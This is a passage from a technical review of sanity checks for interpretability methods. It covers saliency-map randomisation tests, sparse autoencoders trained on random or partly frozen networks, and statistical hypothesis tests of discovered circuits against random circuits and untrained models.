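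Sundararajan and Taly recalculated the correlation using only the pixels that weren't black, and it fell to about 0.4 once they had randomised the output layer. It could hardly fall further, because the method multiplies the gradients by the brightness of each pixel, which is the same in both maps. When they kept the signs, the correlation over the whole image fell to zero. Adebayo and colleagues found the same contrast in their main paper, but noted that the maps still looked much the same, with the bird visible after several stages of randomisation. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that visualisation needed more work, and they did not claim to have shown that the method was trustworthy.

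Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. The two maps can then look alike even if the saliency method works perfectly.

They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map for the trained network should look different from the random network's. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group, in this case the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. The evidence is example maps rather than measured similarities, but it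 shows that Guided Backprop is sometimes sensitive to the weights. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

Bad maps can also pass the randomization test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) examined the structural similarity index, one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used. The index depends partly on the covariance between the two maps. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of zero, so the index is close to zero and the noise appears extremely sensitive to the network's weights. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, which may explain some of their success in the test. Binder and colleagues also blurred the patches that each map rated most important and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Guided Backprop clearly did better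 on that test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

The order of randomisation matters as well. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to a patch of grass, random layers above them cannot make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group with the same number of activations. By a theorem in the paper, under random weights the group with the smaller activations makes the larger positive contribution to a neuron at most about 3% of the time.

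Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in one such network, ResNet-34, its output scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful saliency map should barely change. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomised.

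Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing maps, which removes much of the noise. With this change, gradient-based methods scored worse, but the largest gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

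The other repair does away with the similarity measure and randomises the whole network at once. It compares the entropy of the map's values, a measure of how evenly they are spread out, before and after:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A faithful map should become less orderly when the network does, which gives it a positive score. A map of pure noise is equally disorderly before and after the change, so it scores about zero. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best.

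Critics and defenders of the randomisation test agree that a map should depend on the network's weights. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass, and this seems the most defensible use. The case against Guided Backprop is weaker than it looked in 2018. The method failed on ordinary images, but it passed on tasks designed to have distinctive correct maps and did well in the blurring test. A pass is only weak evidence for a method, since random noise would pass too.

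### How auto-interpretability scoring works

Sparse autoencoders present a similar problem, except that the output to check is a set of descriptions. An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of latents, far too many for people to examine by hand, so researchers get a language model to describe them and then score the descriptions automatically. A typical procedure, known as auto-interpretability, has four steps:

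1. Run a large amount of text through the network and the SAE, and collect the passages on which a latent is most active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what those passages have in common.
3. Give a language model the description and a fresh set of passages, and ask it to predict where the latent is active.
4. Compare its predictions with the latent's real activations.

The third step has several forms. In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model estimates the latent's activation throughout a text, and the score is the correlation between the estimated and real values. This takes a lot of computation. In detection scoring, the model only has to pick out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with certain tokens (words or pieces of words) marked and judges whether the marks fit the description.

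A high score means the description predicts when the latent is active. It does not mean the latent represents anything complicated, or that the network uses it. A latent active only on the word "tasks" is easy to describe and could get a nearly perfect score.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random language models

Heap and colleagues applied this scoring to the Pythia language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate SAEs on the activations of different layers in four kinds of network:

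- the ordinary trained model
- the model with its original random weights, before any training
- the model with every weight matrix redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of the trained one
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place

As a further control, they replaced the trained model's input embeddings with random noise, sampled anew for every token. The word "tasks" would have a different embedding each time it appeared, so the network could not recognise it.

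Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of text and had 64 latents for each dimension of the activations it reconstructed. The team picked 100 latents at random from each SAE and scored them with Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B. Their main measure was the AUC for fuzzing.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and random networks had similar scores, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random networks scored relatively low in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Detection scores and standard measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also similar for the trained and random networks.

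The result was much the same when the team trained some of the SAEs on a billion tokens, or varied the number of latents and how many could be active at once. In one check on the billion-parameter model, they used a tiny SAE with only twice as many latents as activation values and just four latents allowed to be active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less well than the standard SAEs, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar. The score therefore fails to detect some bad autoencoders, in addition to untrained networks.

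The word "similar" is a judgement based on plotted curves, not a formal test. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, an average over 100 latents would have a standard error of 0.015, so a real difference of 0.03 between two networks could easily go unnoticed. The sample would also miss most rare latents. If 1% of the latents in the trained model reflected sophisticated learned concepts, a sample of 100 would contain about one of them, with almost no effect on the average.

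Formal Monte Carlo testing would take a lot of compute, because a researcher would have to train a new SAE on each of at least 19 random copies of the network. Heap and colleagues used five random seeds to estimate the uncertainty for the smallest model.

### Token entropy and what the average score misses

The latents in the trained and random networks differed. Many latents in the random networks were active on a single token. One, in the 20th layer of a fully randomised model, responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. The language model described it as representing people or entities with authority over something, which suggests that the descriptions need checking. By contrast, a latent in the eighth layer of the trained model responded to phrases about economic development, including the word "Authority" in the name of a development agency.

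Heap and colleagues measured this difference using token entropy. For each latent, they took the passages that activated it most and calculated the share *p* of its total activation that fell on each distinct token. The entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all those tokens. If all the activation falls on one token, the entropy is zero. If it is spread equally over eight tokens, the entropy is three bits, using logarithms to base 2. In the trained networks, token entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers combined information from many words into broader concepts. In the random networks it was generally lower and did not show this rise.

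In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues found latents with both high entropy and a high auto-interpretability score only when the network was trained. In the random networks, latents active on a wider range of tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Reporting only the average score would hide this difference. High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, because it was also high in the noise control, where latents were active on many tokens with nothing obvious in common.

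### Contrary findings and the case for taking random networks seriously

Two earlier comparisons had favoured trained networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones. This fits the results of Heap and colleagues, who found a larger gap in small models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones.

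Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the data. Language is sparse, and a rare word often corresponds to a concept by itself. An SAE trained to find rarely active directions will therefore find meaningful ones even if the network has only passed the words along. In chess, a concept that is useful to players, such as a knight fork, may not be rare, and it depends on the positions of several pieces, so there is no particular reason to expect a random network to represent it as a single direction.

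One might reply that the SAEs are doing their job, since a random network still transforms its input and an SAE may describe the result accurately. Heap and colleagues take this possibility seriously. An earlier version of their paper had the title *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Their argument begins with an input *x* that is a sum of a few features from a large set:

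x = Dz + noise

Here *z* lists the strength of each feature, with most entries zero, and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active with the same strengths. An SAE could in principle recover them from the activations before or after the random layer.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed several kinds of data through small random networks. With GloVe, a pretrained set of word embeddings, SAEs could reconstruct the networks' outputs from sparser latent activations than they needed for the inputs. Even structureless noise looked sparse after passing through the networks. Random layers may therefore create some of the sparsity that SAEs exploit, but the team leaves open how much they create and how much they preserve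 from the input.

The noise control suggests that sparsity is not enough to produce interpretable latents. The activations in this control came from a fully trained network, but the descriptions were almost useless because the words no longer had consistent embeddings. The random networks scored well only when each word had a fixed embedding, even a random one.

The reply is therefore right that a latent for "tasks" may accurately describe a random network's activations. But finding the same kind of latent in a trained network is not evidence for the usual conclusion that the network learned it.

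### A trained network with a partly random autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. Their baselines show how much of an SAE's success comes from its own training, whereas a random-network baseline shows how much comes from training the network under study.

An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each latent should be for a given input, and a decoder, which contains the latents' directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions:

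- With a **frozen decoder**, the directions are random and fixed, and only the encoder learns to use them.
- With a **frozen encoder**, the weights that determine which inputs excite each latent are random and fixed. The SAE can still learn the activation thresholds and the directions.
- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, the encoder trains normally, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If a training step takes it too far, the software moves it back.

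The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. The team compared the versions on four measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the network's activations that the SAE reproduces. Interpretability is the accuracy with which GPT-4o-mini, using a description of a latent, distinguishes passages that activate it from passages that don't. Probing measures how well the single most relevant latent predicts a property such as sentiment or a person's profession. For causal editing, researchers transfer some latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then say that Paris is in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

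Korznikov and colleagues summarise the results as 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures do not all come from the same baseline. The probing score belongs to the frozen decoder, and the other two belong to the soft-frozen decoder. The results for one common type of SAE, BatchTopK, show how much each version gives up:

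| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but is far behind on causal editing, and the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. The team drew this frozen decoder's random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the network's activations, which helped its results. With directions drawn uniformly at random, explained variance fell to 0.43.

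The team repeated the experiment with three random seeds on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, for two types of SAE and five frozen variants. That gave 30 comparisons for each measure. The fully trained SAE did significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong in general.

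A non-significant difference also does not show that two versions are equal, especially with three seeds. In the table, the fully trained SAE had a probing score of 0.721 (standard deviation 0.026 across seeds), and the frozen decoder had 0.692 (standard deviation 0.014). A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.08, so the data are compatible both with no advantage for the trained SAE and with an advantage more than twice the observed difference.

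Another problem is that the causal-editing score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. One of the frozen SAEs on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and chance-level probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. On that layer, and on the later layer of Gemma, where the trained SAEs scored about 0.51, there was hardly any successful editing for a baseline to match. The comparison at layer 12 of Gemma is more informative because 0.72 is well above 0.5.

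### Does a soft-frozen decoder still learn?

The soft-frozen decoder produced two of the three headline results, and one could object that it isn't really random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. At that limit, the new direction *d* is related to the starting direction *d₀* by

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where *u* can be any direction at right angles to *d₀*. Training can therefore choose *u* to suit a feature of the network. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in size. By turning 37 degrees, a latent could raise its similarity to a feature from almost nothing to about 0.6.

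Korznikov and colleagues argue that this freedom is negligible. They calculate that the probability that a given feature lies within the permitted angle of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Their calculation rules out a close match, with a similarity of 0.8 or more, but not a partial one. They also observed that one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions had barely moved. Small movements can evidently increase explained variance a lot, but this does not show that the movements are random.

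They also tightened the limit, which tests the objection better. The last row below shows the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, the same directions the soft-frozen versions start from.

| Minimum cosine similarity | Largest turn | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Any | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
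| 0.95 | 18° | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

For causal editing, the objection is largely correct. The score falls only slightly as the limit tightens to 18 degrees, then drops from 0.68 to 0.56 when the directions are fixed. Explained variance drops even more sharply. Even limited movement matters a great deal, so the soft-frozen decoder's success at editing does not show that random directions would do equally well.

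Probing shows no such pattern because probing scores, like interpretability scores, depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and it is free to learn in both the frozen and soft-frozen decoder versions. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter baseline for these two measures, and the trained SAE has a clearer advantage over it. The trained SAE scored 0.72 on probing, compared with 0.64 for the frozen encoder and 0.50 for guessing. Its average interpretability score was 0.90, while only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

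Even so, a random encoder achieved more than half of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing on the probing tasks. With tens of thousands of latents, some will respond to almost any common concept. A probing score of 0.64 is therefore a better reference point than 0.50 for an SAE of this size on this layer. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE, on the same data and with several seeds where possible, and comparing the SAE with the baselines on each measure separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU, so the baselines require only a modest amount of extra compute for a model of this size.

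### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody knows what the right features of a language model are, so neither kind of random baseline can show whether a trained SAE has found them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active in each example. They gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active features, which researchers working with real models would not know.

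In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none (BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200) but still explained about 67% of the variance.

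A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features because 3,200 directions are crowded into 100 dimensions, and many different combinations of directions can add up to nearly the same activation. The features in this experiment occurred independently, unlike most concepts in language, so the team also tested the autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with correlated features. For each true feature, they found the most similar latent and averaged the cosine similarities. At the same sparsity setting, the average was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three, even though all four explained at least 77% of the variance.

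TopK's success did not carry over to a real language model. On Gemma's activations, frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive with the fully trained version as frozen versions of the other types were with theirs.

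## Circuits tested against random circuits and random networks

The evidence for a circuit is usually a faithfulness score, which is hard to judge without a reference point. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about the score of 0.2 that Wang and colleagues (2023) reported for GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary-and-John prompts.

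A larger circuit usually scores better whether or not its extra parts matter, because it leaves less of the network to ablate. On a common version of the scale the best score is 1, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that the whole network achieves it automatically. A circuit's size can also be ambiguous, because researchers differ on which edges (connections between components) to keep. Some keep only the edges that their search selected, while others keep every edge leaving a selected component. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that keeping the extra edges raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

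Faithfulness scores can misrank circuits even when the circuits are the same size. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four automated search methods. It scored faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full network's, then tested the circuits on new prompts. The test measured how often a circuit gave the same answer as the network for most tasks, and how often it gave the correct answer for a task about comparing years. Depending on the search method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Some disagreement is unavoidable because a tiny change in probabilities can flip a close decision, and with 100 test prompts some of the smaller differences may be noise. The type of ablation had a much larger effect. Among altered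 versions of a published circuit for comparing years, 4.4% of pairs were misranked under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation, where the favoured circuit's accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower on average.

### Five tests for a circuit

Shi and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to turn such comparisons into hypothesis tests. They reasoned that an ideal circuit should perform the task as well as the full network, contain everything needed for the task, and contain nothing else. Three strict tests check for these properties, and two more lenient tests compare the circuit with random ones. The table uses the settings from their experiments.

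| Test | Null hypothesis | Test statistic | Reference distribution | The circuit passes if the null is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full network on between 40% and 60% of prompts | How far the observed share is from 50% | Binomial | Not rejected |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the network's scores are unrelated to its original scores | A measure of dependence between the two sets of scores | The same scores, randomly re-paired | Not rejected |
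| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges | Share of irrelevant edges that matter less | Edges added to the circuit at random | Not rejected for any edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits it beats | Random circuits of a chosen size | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Share of random circuits whose removal does less damage | Random circuits from the whole network or from outside the circuit | Rejected |

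Shi and colleagues build a random circuit by taking random walks through the network from input to output, adding the edges of each walk until the circuit reaches the required size. A set of edges picked at random would often contain no path from input to output, which would make it too easy to beat.

Minimality needs a supply of irrelevant edges, but nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant. The team therefore adds a random path to the candidate circuit, creating an "inflated" circuit, and removes one of the new edges. The effect of removing an edge is

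δ = average over prompts of |score with the edge − score without it|

Repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times shows how much the score changes when the edge presumably does nothing. An edge that belongs in the circuit should have a larger δ than most of these changes. Because the team tests many edges, it applies the Bonferroni correction.

The standard is strict. If an edge had a larger effect than 880 of 1,000 added edges, the test would classify it as unnecessary (before the Bonferroni correction), because 88% is significantly below 90%. The random paths might also include edges that the original circuit wrongly left out. Removing those would have a real effect, which would make the circuit's own edges look less important.

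The independence test uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a statistic that can detect both linear and nonlinear relationships. To get a p-value, Shi and colleagues shuffle one set of scores and count how often the shuffled data show stronger dependence than the real data. They divide this count by the number of shuffles without adding 1 to either, so the p-value can be exactly zero, which is the error Phipson and Smyth warned about.

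A circuit can also fail this test for an unimportant reason. Suppose removing the circuit ruins the network's performance, but the damaged network still scores slightly higher on short sentences than on long ones. If the intact network also does better on short sentences, the two networks' scores are dependent and the circuit fails.

### Why 96 out of 100

For the sufficiency test, suppose a researcher draws 100 random circuits and wants to show that her candidate beats more than 90% of all such circuits. If it beat exactly 90% of them, the number it beat in her sample would follow a binomial distribution. It would beat 95 or more with probability 0.058 and 96 or more with probability 0.024. To reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, her candidate must therefore beat at least 96 of the 100.

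To claim that a circuit beats more than 95% of random circuits, a researcher who compares it with 100 of them would need 99 wins. Even 100 wins would not be enough to claim more than 99%, because a circuit that beats exactly 99% of random circuits would win all 100 comparisons 37% of the time. The researcher would need at least 299 random circuits, and the circuit would have to beat them all.

The Monte Carlo formula used for random networks also gives a threshold of 96, since p = 5/101, just under 0.05, when four random circuits do at least as well as the candidate. But it tests the weaker hypothesis that the candidate is a random draw too.

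A circuit found by searching for high faithfulness can easily outperform random circuits of the same size. An effective search would probably find such a circuit in almost any network, including an untrained one. To test whether training produced the circuit, researchers would have to run the same search on networks with random weights and compare the best circuits from those networks with the original.

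The test is harder for a candidate to pass if the random circuits are larger than the candidate. If the candidate contains exactly the edges that the task needs, a random circuit should match it only by containing all of them. For a 24-edge candidate, a random circuit that kept each edge of the network with 90% probability would contain all 24 only about 8% of the time, so a random circuit can include most of the network and still perform badly.

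### Six published circuits

Shi and colleagues tested two hard-coded circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The hard-coded ones came from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known. The other four were:

- **Induction:** repeating a sequence from earlier in the text, such as completing the second "Durs" as "Dursley".
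- **Docstring:** predicting the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- **Indirect object:** choosing the right name in the Mary-and-John prompts.
- **Greater-than:** completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscored the full network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
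| Two hard-coded circuits | Not applicable | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The hard-coded circuits pass the equivalence test by construction. They always tie with the full network, and the test counts only wins, so a perfect copy would have a win rate of zero.

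The docstring circuit passed only one test, and that result is doubtful. It is listed as minimal in the main results, but according to an appendix, only the induction and hard-coded circuits passed the minimality test, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differed clearly from the reference edges.

The team removed edges one at a time from the circuits that failed the minimality test, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit and about half of the greater-than circuit with little or no loss of faithfulness. The indirect-object circuit did not get steadily worse as it shrank, so the effect of an edge evidently depends on which other edges are present.

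All four circuits did well on sufficiency. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full network's edges. The induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits with 30% of the edges.

In the test of partial necessity, removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. The docstring circuit no longer passed the test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the network.

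Strangely, replacing every activation in the network did less damage in this test than replacing only those in the indirect-object or greater-than circuit. This happened when the replacement values came from a similar prompt with the key words changed, but not under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Passing for lack of evidence

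The three strict tests start from the null hypothesis that the circuit is good, and the circuit passes unless the data contradict that hypothesis. A circuit is therefore more likely to pass if the experiment is small or noisy.

Suppose a circuit outscores the full network on 2 of 10 prompts. The equivalence test's null hypothesis is that the true rate is between 40% and 60%. The test gives p = 0.18, so the circuit passes. If the circuit outscores the network on 20 of 100 prompts, the p-value is below 0.0001 and it fails. The observed rate is 20% in both cases, and the circuit passes in the first only because the researcher tested it on fewer prompts.

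Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a bad circuit. The induction circuit passed the independence test (p = 0.67), but this result is hard to interpret without that error rate, especially because the dataset contained only 40 passages of text.

An equivalence test, as statisticians normally use the term, reverses the hypotheses. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, and the null hypothesis is that the true value lies outside it. With the same margin of 40% to 60%, she would run two one-sided tests and have to reject both "the rate is 40% or lower" and "the rate is 60% or higher".

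| Prompts | Wins needed to show equivalence at the 5% level | Chance that a truly even match passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No result is sufficient | 0% |
| 100 | 49 to 51 | 24% |
| 400 | 177 to 223 | 98% |

A researcher who uses too few prompts can now fail to show that a good circuit is equivalent, but collecting less data won't help a bad circuit pass the test.

The win rate is still a poor estimand. A circuit that loses narrowly on every prompt has a win rate of zero, while one that wins half the time and loses the other half by large amounts looks equivalent. The average difference in score is usually more informative. Suppose the researcher decides that a difference of up to 0.2 is negligible. She can claim equivalence at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests uses 5%. With an observed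 difference of −0.05 and a standard error of 0.12, the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.15, so she can't claim equivalence. With four times as many prompts and the same average, it would run from −0.15 to 0.05, which would be narrow enough to claim it.

Large differences can also cancel out in an average, so she may want to apply a second margin to the average absolute difference. For the independence test, she could set a limit on how much performance may remain after the circuit is removed and show that the true figure is below it. Each margin needs a justification, since almost any circuit would pass if the margin were wide enough.

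### Choosing the random circuits

Makou and colleagues (2026) found 75 circuits for copying text in five Pythia models, and each circuit outperformed all 100 random sets of edges of the same size. *MechRL* (2026), which trains software agents to search for circuits, replaces each discovered circuit with a random subgraph of equal size to check that its faithfulness depends on the particular edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that random edges did not restore the behaviour it studied in any of four models.

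Random circuits can perform much closer to the discovered circuit when the network is small. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) studies a transformer that detects top quarks from the sprays of particles they produce. The discovered circuit used six of the network's 16 attention heads and had an AUC of 0.953. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 8 of 200 did at least as well as the circuit. The Monte Carlo p-value is 9/201, or about 0.045. There are only 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16, so a researcher could test them all. If the sample is representative, about 320 would match or beat the published circuit.

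The layers from which random heads are drawn also matter. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared selected attention heads with ten random sets from the same layers. In the language model OLMo, ablating one selected set, concentrated in the first layer, reduced accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, while ablating random sets reduced it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The selected set's effect was 1.4 times the random average, but it had seemed twice as large as the random effect in a comparison with just one random set. In a Pythia model, ablating the selected heads reduced accuracy by 38 points, while the results for random sets ranged from a drop of 73 points to a gain of 1. Ablating almost anything in the first layer can disrupt the rest of the network, so random heads from that layer are a noisy reference. Random heads from the whole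 network would have made the selected heads look more important, but only because most of the random heads would have come from less sensitive layers.

A circuit can outperform well-matched random circuits and still not be specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five language models for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions. They compared each circuit with random circuits that had the same numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks, the layers that process each word separately. For most tasks, ablating the real circuit did clearly more damage than ablating the random ones.

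They then ablated the circuits for the other five tasks. With one discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did on average. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits overlapped heavily because they shared many MLP blocks, so much of an "addition circuit" found this way may be components that the network needs for every task. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next.

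The right comparison depends on the claim. Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size and type can show that the choice of components matters. To test whether a circuit is specific to addition, it is fairer to compare it with circuits that the same method finds for other tasks.

### Eighty-five perfect circuits

A circuit may be highly unusual among random circuits even if many others are equally good. Most networks have too many subgraphs to check them all, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

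Of all the possible circuits in the network, 85 reproduced the XOR function perfectly when run with the rest of the network deleted. Each of these circuits had an average of 536 interpretations, or more than 45,000 in total, that treated every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and were consistent with the neurons' activations.

Testing against random circuits would not show which of the 85 circuits to believe. A network of this shape has about 10,600 subgraphs in which every edge lies on a path from an input to the output. Fewer than 1% of these are perfect, so many of the 85 would probably pass a sufficiency test easily.

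The count makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because circuits that differ by a single edge count separately. But choosing the sparsest circuit still did not leave a unique explanation. The median number of explanations found by this method rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. The number fell when the team trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, up to four, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

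The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search the whole network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. No one knows whether large language models have as many equally good circuits, but Makou and colleagues found that structurally different circuits in Pythia were largely interchangeable.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues cite the exhaustive search as evidence that incompatible explanations also exist for random networks, but this evidence is thin. The original paper reports only that some randomly initialised networks happened to compute a logic gate and also had more than one explanation. Those networks did compute the gate, so finding a circuit for it was not a false positive. The result shows that multiple explanations can arise without training, but not that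 circuit discovery would find a convincing language circuit in an untrained language model.

### Alignment maps that fit random networks

The evidence of false positives is stronger for causal abstraction, a method in which the researcher proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables inside the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end in "Juana". Their algorithm chooses the answer using one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABBA, as here, or ABAB.

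To test whether a network uses the same variable, researchers perform an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on the Juana prompt and on a second prompt with the order ABAB.
2. Use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to convert each set of activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to represent the variable.
3. Copy those coordinates from the second prompt into the first.
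4. Convert the result back into ordinary activations and let the network finish.

Changing the variable to ABAB makes the algorithm answer "Kristi", so the network should do the same. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. Researchers train the alignment map to maximize this accuracy, and usually restrict the map to linear functions such as rotations.

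Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, a perfect map always exists under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations can produce each possible output.
- The network's structure can accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
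- The network solves the task.

An unrestricted map can in effect identify each input from its activations and replace them with activations that produce the required answer. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so the team also tried to train one.

The experiments used small neural networks as nonlinear alignment maps. In a simple network trained to compare pairs of vectors, these maps achieved nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. They still exceeded 80% when the same type of network had random weights. On the name prompts, the maps achieved perfect accuracy in randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models could not do the task, so they did not even satisfy the theorem's last assumption. Much of the accuracy evidently came from the alignment maps.

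The two smallest models gave lower accuracy after full training than with random weights. A Monte Carlo test against random copies would therefore give no evidence that training had produced the algorithm, even though the trained models' accuracy might look impressive by itself.

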